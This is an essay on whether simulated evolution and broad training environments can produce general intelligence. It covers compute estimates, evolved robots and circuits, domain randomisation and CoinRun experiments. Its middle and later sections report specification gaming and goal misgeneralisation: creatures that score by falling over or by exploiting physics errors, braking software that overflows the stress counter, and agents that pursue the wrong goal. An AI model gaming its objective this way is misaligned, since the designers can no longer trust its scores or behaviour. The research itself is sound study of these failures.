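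Evidence from animals outside our ancestry is more useful, because intelligent observers could exist on a planet where no other lineage became intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty, who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

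So the path from a worm to an animal that uses tools probably didn't take extraordinary luck. But there is no similar evidence for the steps before and after it. Nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin may have been very improbable, and no other lineage has reached human-level abilities. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on the first approach, the evolutionary record is still compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, though it rules out many specific ways it could have been hard.

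### How much computation evolution used

Premise 3 is about computing power, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Ajeya Cotra's report on when AI might transform the world economy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), includes a well-known estimate called the *evolution anchor*, which takes four steps.

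1. Time. The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra rounds this to 10¹⁶.
2. Population. The average ancestor over that period was probably tiny, so she treats it as a nematode, a small worm, and assumes that 10²¹ were alive at any time.
3. Computation per animal. She assumes that a nematode's nervous system does the equivalent of 10⁴ FLOP per second.
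4. Total. The whole population performs 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and over 10¹⁶ seconds that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra multiplies seven billion humans by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and gets 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, so all living human brains together do about as much computation as all the worms.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had the largest training run of 2019, at about 10²³ FLOP by Cotra's estimate. The evolution anchor is 10¹⁸ times larger. Even if training runs have since grown by a factor of 10,000, the anchor is still 10¹⁴ times larger. Cotra doubts that this is the best anchor and also uses five others.

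Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals. They assume that each of the 10¹⁹ insects has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, which makes 10²⁴ neurons, and multiply by ten to cover other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes from about 1 FLOP with a very abstract model to about 10¹⁰ with a very detailed one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than real time. They estimate that this would require 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second.

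The top of that range follows from their inputs (10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴), but the bottom doesn't. With 1 FLOP per neuron, the same multiplication gives 10³⁴, a thousand times more than the 10³¹ they report. Their range is also a speed the computer must sustain for a year, whereas Cotra's figure is a total number of operations. Multiplying by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year converts the published range to 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, and Cotra's 10⁴¹ falls near the lower end.

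When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10³¹ FLOP per second after a century. They therefore think that copying evolution directly is infeasible, and that premise 3 depends on how much of evolution's work an engineer can skip.

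An engineer could probably skip much of what evolution did. Much of natural selection went into contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Selection often didn't favor intelligence, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, with tasks that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, for all anyone knows. Premise 3 looks plausible if the factor is 10²⁵ but fails badly if it is 10⁵.

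The compute estimate could instead be too low, because evolution on Earth may have been lucky. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, repeating the result would take about a million simulated histories on average, which raises 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁴⁷. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects criticisms of Cotra's figure in a table that includes a factor of up to a million for selection effects.

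Ahuja and Schmidt also estimated an upper limit on the total from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. They calculate that if living things turned energy into computation as efficiently as a brain does, the limit would be 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. That looks much too low. The Sun delivers about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ joules to the Earth every second, or about 3 × 10³³ joules over 600 million years. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so the limit should be above 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Unless only a tiny fraction of the sunlight counts, energy doesn't rule out Cotra's figure or even much larger ones.

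### The cost of the world around the brains

Cotra's estimate and Shulman and Bostrom's range both cover only nervous systems. But nervous systems respond to an environment, which the computer would also have to simulate. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose training had to keep track of the board as well as the network. He doesn't know how detailed a world would have to be for intelligence to evolve in it. At the low end of computing power, he suggests the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Towards the high end, he mentions a supercomputer built to model the atmosphere alone, at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

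The total computation depends heavily on this choice. By Cotra's figures, a worm's nervous system needs 10⁴ FLOP per second, so one Minecraft world needs as much computation as 50 million worms. If every worm had its own world, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. If 50 million worms shared each world, the total would only double, although a world that tracks 50 million worms would need more computation than an ordinary game. Simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would need about 10⁶⁰ FLOP, according to the table in Ahuja and Schmidt's report.

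A commenter on Sempere's Effective Altruism Forum essay thought the simulated world could be much simpler, with the AI playing fairly easy games for an extremely long time. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the most natural environment is the best one for evolving intelligence. They would prefer an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning over fast reflexes. They considered giving the evolving minds robot bodies to avoid having to simulate physics, but robots operate in real time, so the process might take millions of years.

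Replacing the savannah with simple games would take less computation, but the designer would have to know which games require general intelligence. Repeating human evolution was supposed to avoid that problem. Human history doesn't show which games would work, because no animal became intelligent by playing them. The more a simulation differs from the ancestral world, the weaker human evolution becomes as evidence that it will produce general intelligence.

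### Which parts of the ancestral world mattered

*Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (Ngo, 2020) contrasts two hypotheses about this choice of environment. On the *easy paths hypothesis*, many environments lead training fairly directly to general intelligence. On the *hard paths hypothesis*, such environments are rare, and most environments leave an agent stuck with narrow skills that no small change can improve. Ngo takes the hard paths hypothesis seriously because AI researchers have so often thought that a task required general intelligence when it didn't, as with chess, Go and StarCraft.

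He lists features of our ancestors and their surroundings that may have steered them towards general intelligence:

- large groups
- the calories in cooked meat
- the need to coordinate while hunting
- sexual selection, with the possibility of infidelity
- a long childhood with parental care
- the benefits of teaching
- the benefits of noticing when others broke the rules
- nimble fingers
- a flexible voice
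- sharp senses

Ngo says the list is incomplete, and nobody knows which of these features were necessary. Suppose all ten were, and each occurs independently in half of all environments. Then only one environment in 1,024 would have all ten, or one in ten billion if each feature occurred in a tenth of environments. The features surely aren't independent, since teaching is more useful in a large group with long childhoods, so the full set would be less rare than these estimates.

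A designer can put all ten features into her simulation rather than wait for them to coincide by chance. Some would be difficult to simulate, though. Hands are useful because they can do so many things with so many objects, and Ngo points out that even the best video games come nowhere near simulating this. She would also have to guess at whatever is missing from the list. Trial and error could help only if each trial took little compute. Testing every combination of ten features takes 1,024 runs, which is feasible in a grid world but not if each run takes 10⁴¹ FLOP.

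Ngo also proposes a thought experiment in which every animal species has as many neurons as humans, without added weight or energy use, and their brains evolve for a hundred million years while their bodies stay the same. He expects that most species would still not become capable of advanced mathematics or science, because many are too solitary to benefit from language and many lack limbs that could use complex tools. Nobody can run this experiment, so his prediction is a guess. If it is right, large brains and plenty of time are not enough, and whatever else is needed must come from the environment.

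Some replies to Ngo's essay gave reasons to worry less. One commenter observed that researchers were still limited by algorithms and computing power on the tasks they already had. Ngo answered that different environments might still speed up progress, but he conceded that the case that environments were already a bottleneck was much weaker than the case that they would become one in the coming decades. Another commenter pointed out that language had been hard to evolve because speaking is useless until somebody can understand. An AI that learns from human text doesn't face this problem. Ngo agreed and said that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had made him think the environment mattered less than he had supposed.

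### Writing the learning algorithm by hand

Steven Byrnes thinks engineers will not need to repeat evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the human genome to the code an engineer writes, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained system. Engineers take the place of evolution in this analogy because they write the learning algorithm themselves. Byrnes notes that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds without breeding generations of aircraft, and that people invented every well-known learning algorithm.

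He expects this to continue because automated search suits algorithms that are very complicated but take little computation to run. A program that recognises trucks in photographs, for example, depends on countless details about how trucks look, but a computer can run it thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, work by fairly simple principles, such as the expectation that things seen once will turn up again. But a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so a search that has to run millions of candidates is a very poor way to find one.

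If engineers could write something that learns as well as a newborn, they would need only the computation of one lifetime, which by Cotra's figures is 10¹⁷ times less than the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP. A human brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, uses 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra is sceptical that training will take so little computation. Systems such as GPT-3 and AlphaStar had already trained on far more experience than one human lifetime contains, and babies may be born knowing a good deal about faces, objects and language. Her central estimate under this approach is about a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, which is still 10¹⁴ times less than the evolution anchor.

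Byrnes's reply addresses the computation needed to evolve a learner, but the learner also needs something to learn from. He imagines a system that reads books, watches films and interacts with the world, and he says that even a capable learning algorithm may not reach general intelligence if its reward or environment is wrong. He thinks it needs, among other things, a culture full of ideas. This doesn't show that simulation is sufficient, because books and films contain information from the real world. So does the engineers' algorithm. It includes, for example, the principle that things tend to stay close together in space and time, which engineers already knew but which had to arise through trial and error in evolution.

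### Simulated evolution without a stated goal

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to evolve intelligent behaviour on a small scale without giving the computer a score to maximise. Hahm's 2022 proposal has no such score, or fitness function. He argues that there is no agreed numerical measure of intelligence and that any single score can be gamed. His agents would reproduce only by eating enough virtual atoms, from a limited stock, to build a child. When an agent died, its atoms would return to the world. The world would have to be closed, because agents on an endless plain could move away instead of competing. As one species improved, its rivals would have to improve too, which should keep the environment challenging.

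The designer of such a world no longer has to specify a goal but still has to write the environment. Hahm acknowledges that the designer must program each kind of sense separately and supply a first organism that can already move, eat and reproduce, with some built-in drive to do so.

Hahm (2025), in *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals*, describes a simulation of this general kind, in which he tried several types of brain in wheeled robots, jointed robots and soft robots made of small blocks. The most successful brains were simple neural networks whose connections kept changing during the animal's life. Soft bodies did better than jointed ones, and a world made of blocks that the animals could alter was harder for them than a flat plain. In the best case, the animals maintained nearly half of their population by feeding and reproducing on their own, and the rest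 depended on outside support. Hahm also used searches that rewarded fitness or novelty, so these experiments don't show what evolution can do without a score.

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have come closer to a direct test. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes their study, led by Aaron Walsman with Joseph Bejjani as first author. One of their worlds is a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares with 10,000 agents, each controlled by a small neural network. Agents have to find food and water, avoid hazards and reproduce. Offspring inherit their parent's network with random mutations. Only these mutations change the networks, because agents don't learn during their lives and receive no reward.

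The team varied what the agents could sense and how large the world was. Some agents could detect only their own square, while others could see nearby squares or had a compass. When food and water were far apart, agents with better senses reliably evolved to make long trips between them. In one simulation, agents with compasses travelled from the sea onto the land and back again. Better senses also affected whether agents evolved to attack each other for food. In small worlds these behaviours came and went because an early accident or a harmful mutation could wipe them out, while larger populations had time to recover.

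These results show that useful behaviour can evolve without a stated goal, and that a bigger world can make it more dependable, but the behaviour is still far from general intelligence. The designers had put the food, the water, the compass and the ability to attack into the world, and evolution produced good ways to combine them. The scale was also tiny compared with evolutionary history, with tens of thousands of agents where Cotra assumes 10²¹ worms. Walsman hopes that larger worlds will produce behaviour like that of an octopus or a bird, but he doesn't yet know whether this would take an enormous world or a small one with the right design.

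## Evolved robots and circuits: fitting the simulator, using the real world

The Kempner agents existed only in simulation. A genetic algorithm can also test its candidates on a real robot or chip and score the results. Researchers in the 1990s used both simulation and real hardware, and comparing the two approaches shows which failures come from the simulator and which would occur without one.

### The objection to simulating everything

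*Evolutionary robotics* (Wahde, 2007) describes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as particularly pessimistic about transferring results from simulation to reality, and gives several reasons for doubt. Moving objects and changing light are hard to model, every sensor and motor is noisy, and supposedly identical parts differ. One team measured two sensors of the same type and found that the range of one was nearly twice that of the other, so a simulation based on their average would match neither.

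In *Artificial Evolution*, Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997) gave a reason for using real robots that bears more directly on general intelligence. They believed that most intelligent behaviour in animals, including humans, consists of everyday survival skills and the coordination of senses with movement. A useful simulation would therefore have to reproduce in detail how a body senses and acts, and they thought it "frankly easier to use robots situated in the real world" than to build one.

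They made an exception for simple robots in simple surroundings, where simulation had already worked well. They found that once a robot had even a crude camera, the simulation became difficult to write and very slow to run. Simulators have since become faster but no easier to write.

### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. His genetic algorithm altered the bodies and the networks together, typically in populations of 300. Many evolved to swim, crawl or hop. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes how some of the creatures behaved at first.

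Sims wanted creatures that could walk, so he scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault. When a ten-metre tower topples without slipping, its centre of gravity moves about five metres sideways, so it averages about half a metre per second without walking, and a taller tower scores higher. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before the scoring began.

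Rewording a goal doesn't always work the first time. Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping creatures by scoring the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. This time some runs produced a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot into the air and scoring nearly ten times better than before.

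Another of Sims's problems was an error in the physics. His first simulator used the *Euler method*, which moves each body part forward in small time steps as if its speed and the force on it were constant during each step. The resulting error is easy to calculate for a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. A real spring without friction keeps the same energy, but under the Euler method each step multiplies the energy by

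1 + (ωh)²

where ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second and h is the length of a step in seconds. Suppose h is 0.01. A flipper with ω = 1 takes about six seconds to swing there and back, and it gains only 1% in energy over 100 steps, or one second. A small part with ω = 20 twitches about three times a second. It gains 4% at every step, so after one second it has about 50 times the energy it started with.

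Sims's simulator was more complicated than the spring but had the same weakness. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims's published system uses a more accurate method that adjusts the length of its time steps.

In the third case, in 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded stops that put little stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress. On a real carrier, the same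 programs would presumably have torn the aircraft apart.

The twitching swimmers and the braking software depended on errors in the simulator, so a trial on real hardware would have exposed them. The towers did not depend on such errors, since a real tower would also earn points by falling over. Training in the real world would correct the physics but not the badly worded goal.

People repaired all of these faults after seeing that the results were absurd. Like the designer who watched his mower roll into the pond, they brought information from the real world into the training. That is easy enough with one goal and a creature on a screen. A task generator with millions of goals would produce far more results than anybody could watch, and some faults would produce results that don't look absurd.

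### Evolving on a real robot

Husbands and colleagues built a robot that hung from a movable frame above a small arena, so that a genetic algorithm could test candidates on it for days without tangled cables or flat batteries. The robot had a camera, but its control network received only the average brightness of up to three circular patches of the image. The algorithm evolved the size and position of the patches as well as the network. Testing one generation of 30 candidates took about an hour and a half.

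The team made the task harder in stages. The robot first had to approach a wall covered in white paper, then a much narrower strip of paper. Within six generations of the second stage, the best controller could reach the strip from many starting positions. It also coped with smaller, differently shaped and moving targets, none of which had appeared in training, so the physical robot did gain some ability beyond the tasks it was trained on.

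In the last stage, the robot had to approach a paper triangle and ignore a rectangle of the same width and height. It succeeded after about 15 more generations. The team found that the winning controller used only two patches. It turned while they looked the same and drove straight ahead when they differed, which was enough to make it fix on the triangle's sloping edge. Nothing in the arena required it to recognise triangles, and a rectangle hung at an angle might have attracted it just as well. A real environment can therefore also be too narrow to rule out tricks.

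### A circuit that used its own silicon

Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, evolved circuits without a simulator. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), he used a 10 by 10 corner of cells on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections a computer can rewrite. A string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and which neighbours it connected to.

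The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at a different voltage for each. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one and allowed no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell responded in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the low tone lasted a thousandth of a second. If we slowed everything down until a cell took one second to respond, a cycle of the high tone would last about five and a half hours and a cycle of the low tone more than two days.

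The genetic algorithm loaded each of 50 candidates onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order and measured the output. The score was the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. Evolution failed when Thompson scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold. He also had to adjust the calculation because small measurement effects raised the scores of useless circuits that passed the input straight to the output.

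At five seconds per candidate, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. No circuit in the first generation could do any part of the task. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did the task without visible error.

Thompson then froze the cells one at a time to see whether performance fell. Only 32 of the 100 were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet freezing one of them badly reduced performance. Thompson thought these cells were affecting their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit was also not working digitally. A logic gate is a group of transistors, and evolution had used whatever those transistors did when connected in ways that no digital designer would allow.

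An ordinary digital simulation would have represented each cell as a 0 or a 1, with signals travelling only along the wires. The unconnected cells would have made no difference, so selection couldn't have favoured them. On the real chip, selection could use their effects whether or not Thompson knew about them.

### How well the circuit travelled

A circuit that depends on the details of one chip may fail on another, even of the same model. Thompson raised this worry himself, and his experiment has become a standard example of it. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the specific temperatures in the laboratory and exploited manufacturing quirks of its chip.

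Thompson's own measurements are less dramatic. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time. He also moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, though he didn't try a second chip in this experiment. The circuit's score fell by about 7% in the new region. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

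So the circuit had overfitted to one patch of silicon, but the loss was modest and took about 2% of the original number of generations to repair. A different chip might have caused a larger loss. As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, though he wasn't certain this would work. The proposal implies that a real chip in a real laboratory is still only one training environment, and that selecting circuits there gives little assurance that they will work in other environments unless those are included too.

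Training on real hardware can also produce robust solutions. Lehman and colleagues describe two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. Many spun their way there instead of steering. The spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at higher speeds than the textbook solution and was less sensitive to differences between individual robots.

### An oscillator that was a radio

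A later hardware experiment depended even more on its surroundings. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal, and got a radio instead. The circuit output a repeating signal, as the score required, but it was receiving that signal rather than generating it. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial and picked up radio waves from nearby computers.

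A designer simulating an oscillator would have no reason to include the radio emissions of office equipment. The evolved circuit was also useless as an oscillator because it depended on receiving an outside signal. Far from any computer, it would presumably have produced no oscillation. Like Sims's towers, it met the goal as worded but not as intended, although no simulator was involved.

Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell had difficulty establishing how the evolved circuits worked, even those that solved the task as intended. This makes it harder to predict where such a circuit will fail, because nobody can list the conditions it depends on.

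Bird and Layzell conclude from the radio that only unconstrained physical systems in real environments can construct new kinds of sensor, according to an abstract of their work in FoAM's *adaptive machines*. Their one earlier example is an electrochemical device that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask built in the 1950s, which grew its own "ear". In both cases the components responded to many kinds of physical influence, and nobody had fixed in advance what each component was for. A simulated component, by contrast, responds only to the influences somebody has programmed.

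### Jakobi's answer: simulate less

Nick Jakobi, who worked with Husbands and Harvey, looked for a way to use simulation without copying the world. In 1995 the three of them simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared sensors. They calculated each sensor's reading from the distance and angle of nearby objects, and set the constants in the formula using measurements from the real robot. Husbands and colleagues say that controllers evolved in the simulation behaved almost identically on the real robot.

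Wahde reports that simulation and reality matched most closely when the simulated noise was about as strong as the noise measured in reality. With much more noise, some simulated robots came to use the noise to score well, which the real robots couldn't reproduce. Adding randomness is therefore not enough to stop a policy from fitting the simulator, because the policy can fit the randomness too.

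Jakobi's later *minimal simulations* use randomness more selectively. The procedure is roughly as follows.

1. Choose one behaviour, and identify the few features of the real world that a robot needs in order to perform it.
2. Model those features, using measurements where possible.
3. Change everything else in the simulator at random from one trial to the next, so that a policy can't rely on it.
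4. Vary the modelled features a little as well, to allow for errors in the measurements.
5. Keep the policies that succeed reliably across trials, and test the best on the real robot.

An invented example shows why the third step works. Suppose one policy exploits a quirk of the simulator, scoring 100 when the quirk is present and 20 when it is absent. A second policy uses only features that also exist in reality and always scores 80. If the quirk is present in every trial, selection favours the first policy. If the designer removes it from a random half of the trials, the first policy averages 60 and selection favours the second. Scoring each policy by its worst trial, an option Wahde recommends for finding general solutions, increases the second policy's lead from 20 points to 60.

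A controller evolved in a very crude simulation can still work in a real robot if the task is simple. Wahde evolved a controller for pushing rubbish towards the walls of an arena, using a simulator that was not modelled on any particular robot. After he rescaled the wheel speeds and sensor readings, the controller worked almost as well in a real Khepera robot. He attributes this to the simplicity of the problem.

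Domain randomisation is a later form of Jakobi's idea, applied to much larger neural networks. With both methods, the designer no longer has to get every detail right, but she still has to know which features the robot needs, because the method deliberately makes the rest useless. She can work this out for a robot that follows a corridor, but a general agent has no single behaviour to work from, and almost any feature of the world could matter to some goal it might have. Randomising the power supply would stop a simulated circuit from relying on a false model of it, but it would not reproduce the way Thompson's unconnected cells affected their neighbours.

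Another approach is to leave the last part of the learning to the real robot. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot for which Antoine Cully and his team evolved a large collection of different gaits in simulation. When the robot broke a leg, it tried gaits from the collection in the real world and in under two minutes found one that worked. The simulator only had to supply a varied enough collection, because the real-world trials showed which gait worked on the damaged robot. When the team asked for a gait in which no foot touched the ground, they expected there to be none, but the simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

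### Senses from a catalogue

*Metasensor* (2024) notes that even when a robot's body and controller evolve together, evolution usually just chooses the sensors from the designer's library of ready-made ones. It argues that this leaves robots less suited to their environments and less robust than living organisms.

It is less clear how much this matters for general intelligence. People cannot sense radio waves, yet they discovered them and built receivers. An agent with ordinary cameras and microphones could in principle do the same if it could reason and experiment well enough, but only in an environment that has radio waves.

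## CoinRun: how many training levels an agent needs, and which goal it learns

Thompson's circuit lost about 7% of its score when he moved it to another patch of silicon, but that was a single trial. A video game with computer-generated levels allows far more precise measurement of overfitting, because an experimenter can train one agent on 100 levels and another on 1,000, then test both on thousands of new ones. Researchers at OpenAI built CoinRun for this purpose and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

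CoinRun is a side-view platform game in which a character runs and jumps through a level. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt. The agent sees a small colour image centred on the character and is rewarded only for collecting the coin. The task generator builds each level from a number called a seed. There are about four billion seeds, so levels almost never repeat by chance.

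### From 100 levels to two million

The team trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, while the ninth got a new level at every attempt, about two million in all. The team then tested every agent, without further learning, on new levels from the same generator. They ran the experiment five times with each of two neural networks, a small one with three layers and a deeper one. The table shows the average percentage of levels the agents solved.

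| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Generalisation gap | Smaller network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 | 72.5 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 | 75.6 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 | 78.4 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 84.0 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 | 90.0 |

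With 100 training levels, the deeper network solved almost every level it had practised on but failed a third of the new ones. The gap between its success rates on practised and new levels had nearly closed by 4,000 training levels. The smaller network still had a gap of 12 percentage points at 4,000 levels and needed 16,000 to bring it below 2. Even with unlimited training levels, it solved only 90% of new ones.

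The number of levels needed also depends on the game. The same team tried random mazes where the agent could see only the squares around it. An agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000 training mazes. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all the games, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

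Cobbe and colleagues also gave agents the levels in a fixed order. Every attempt began at level one and continued until the agent failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the team then shuffled the order, it found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Researchers had long measured progress with Atari games, where agents train in roughly this way.

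### Why the gap closes

As with the two-door tasks described earlier, memorising every answer takes more memory than storing a general rule. CoinRun has seven actions, so recording a route of 200 steps takes up to about 560 bits. That comes to 7 kilobytes for 100 levels and 140 megabytes for two million, while a rule such as jumping when there is a pit ahead takes the same space however many levels there are.

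Practice probably matters even more than memory. If each agent made about two million attempts, an agent with 100 training levels could try each level about 20,000 times. An agent with 16,000 levels could try each about 125 times, and one with an unlimited supply would see each level only once. An agent that never sees a level twice gains nothing by memorising it, but the pits it meets there still give it practice for pits in later levels.

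The CoinRun team also tried overriding some of an agent's moves at random while training it on 500 levels. This improved its score on new levels more than standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights in the network. Presumably, one wrong step is enough to make a memorised sequence of moves fail, while a general rule such as jumping over pits still works.

In many Procgen games, adding training levels beyond a certain point raised the score even on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because the mixture of levels works as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help on others. If so, variety helped the agent learn as well as preventing it from memorising, which supports the view that broad training produces general abilities, at least within one game.

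The same generator produced both the training levels and the new levels, with the same physics and kinds of obstacle, so none of these tests measured the reality gap. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats an agent trained on unlimited CoinRun levels as the gold standard for generalisation, but even that agent has only seen coins at the end of a level.

### Moving the coin

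In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

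Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often on the way. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points could have come entirely from avoiding obstacles better, rather than from pursuing the coin. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, however, the agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it, so the coin may have had some influence on the agent.

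To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply going right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right.

The agent also had a *critic*, a component that predicts future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses moves. The critic's predictions were highest when the character was just in front of the wall, and a coin in the picture made no discernible difference to them. So the agent's two components had learned different wrong goals, and examining only the critic would have given a misleading idea of how the agent would behave.

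### Two goals with the same score

The training objective J from the first section shows why training didn't correct the mistake. Suppose one policy goes to the coin and another goes to the right-hand end, and they are equally good at avoiding obstacles. In every training level they take the same route and get the same score, so

J(coin policy) − J(right-hand policy) = (1/n) × (0 + 0 + … + 0) = 0

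The difference is zero for any number of levels n, so a billion more levels with the coin at the end would not help. The usual test for overfitting would not reveal the problem either, because the right-hand policy does just as well on new levels from the same generator, which makes its generalisation gap zero.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training case but diverge elsewhere, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one. The proof does not show how likely this is. The likelihood depends on which goal the network learns more easily, which is hard to guess in advance.

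In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Their agents instead tended to follow shape more than colour.

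Brown and Young also trained many of the agents on a second object after the first. The goal an agent learned in the first stage still influenced its choices after the second, so retraining an agent that has learned a wrong goal may not remove that goal completely. Brown and Young could predict much of the agents' behaviour from their training history, but it isn't clear that this would work outside such simple mazes.

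Language models that use software tools can develop a similar problem. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned to answer factual questions by searching the web and mathematical ones by running code. The factual questions always had particular formatting. When the researchers added that formatting to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web.

### How much variation corrected it

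If the coin lies elsewhere in some of the training levels, the two policies no longer tie. Let α be the fraction of such levels, and d the average number of points that the right-hand policy loses on them. Then

J(coin policy) − J(right-hand policy) = α × d

Suppose the coin policy always collects the coin and the right-hand policy does so in 55% of the altered levels. Then d is 45 points, and if α is 2%, the coin policy leads by only 0.9 points. Even so, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test, and higher percentages helped more.

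The variation doesn't have to cover every position either. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin appeared only in the last 20% of a training level, at varying positions, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. This is good evidence that breadth can produce abilities the designer didn't specify.

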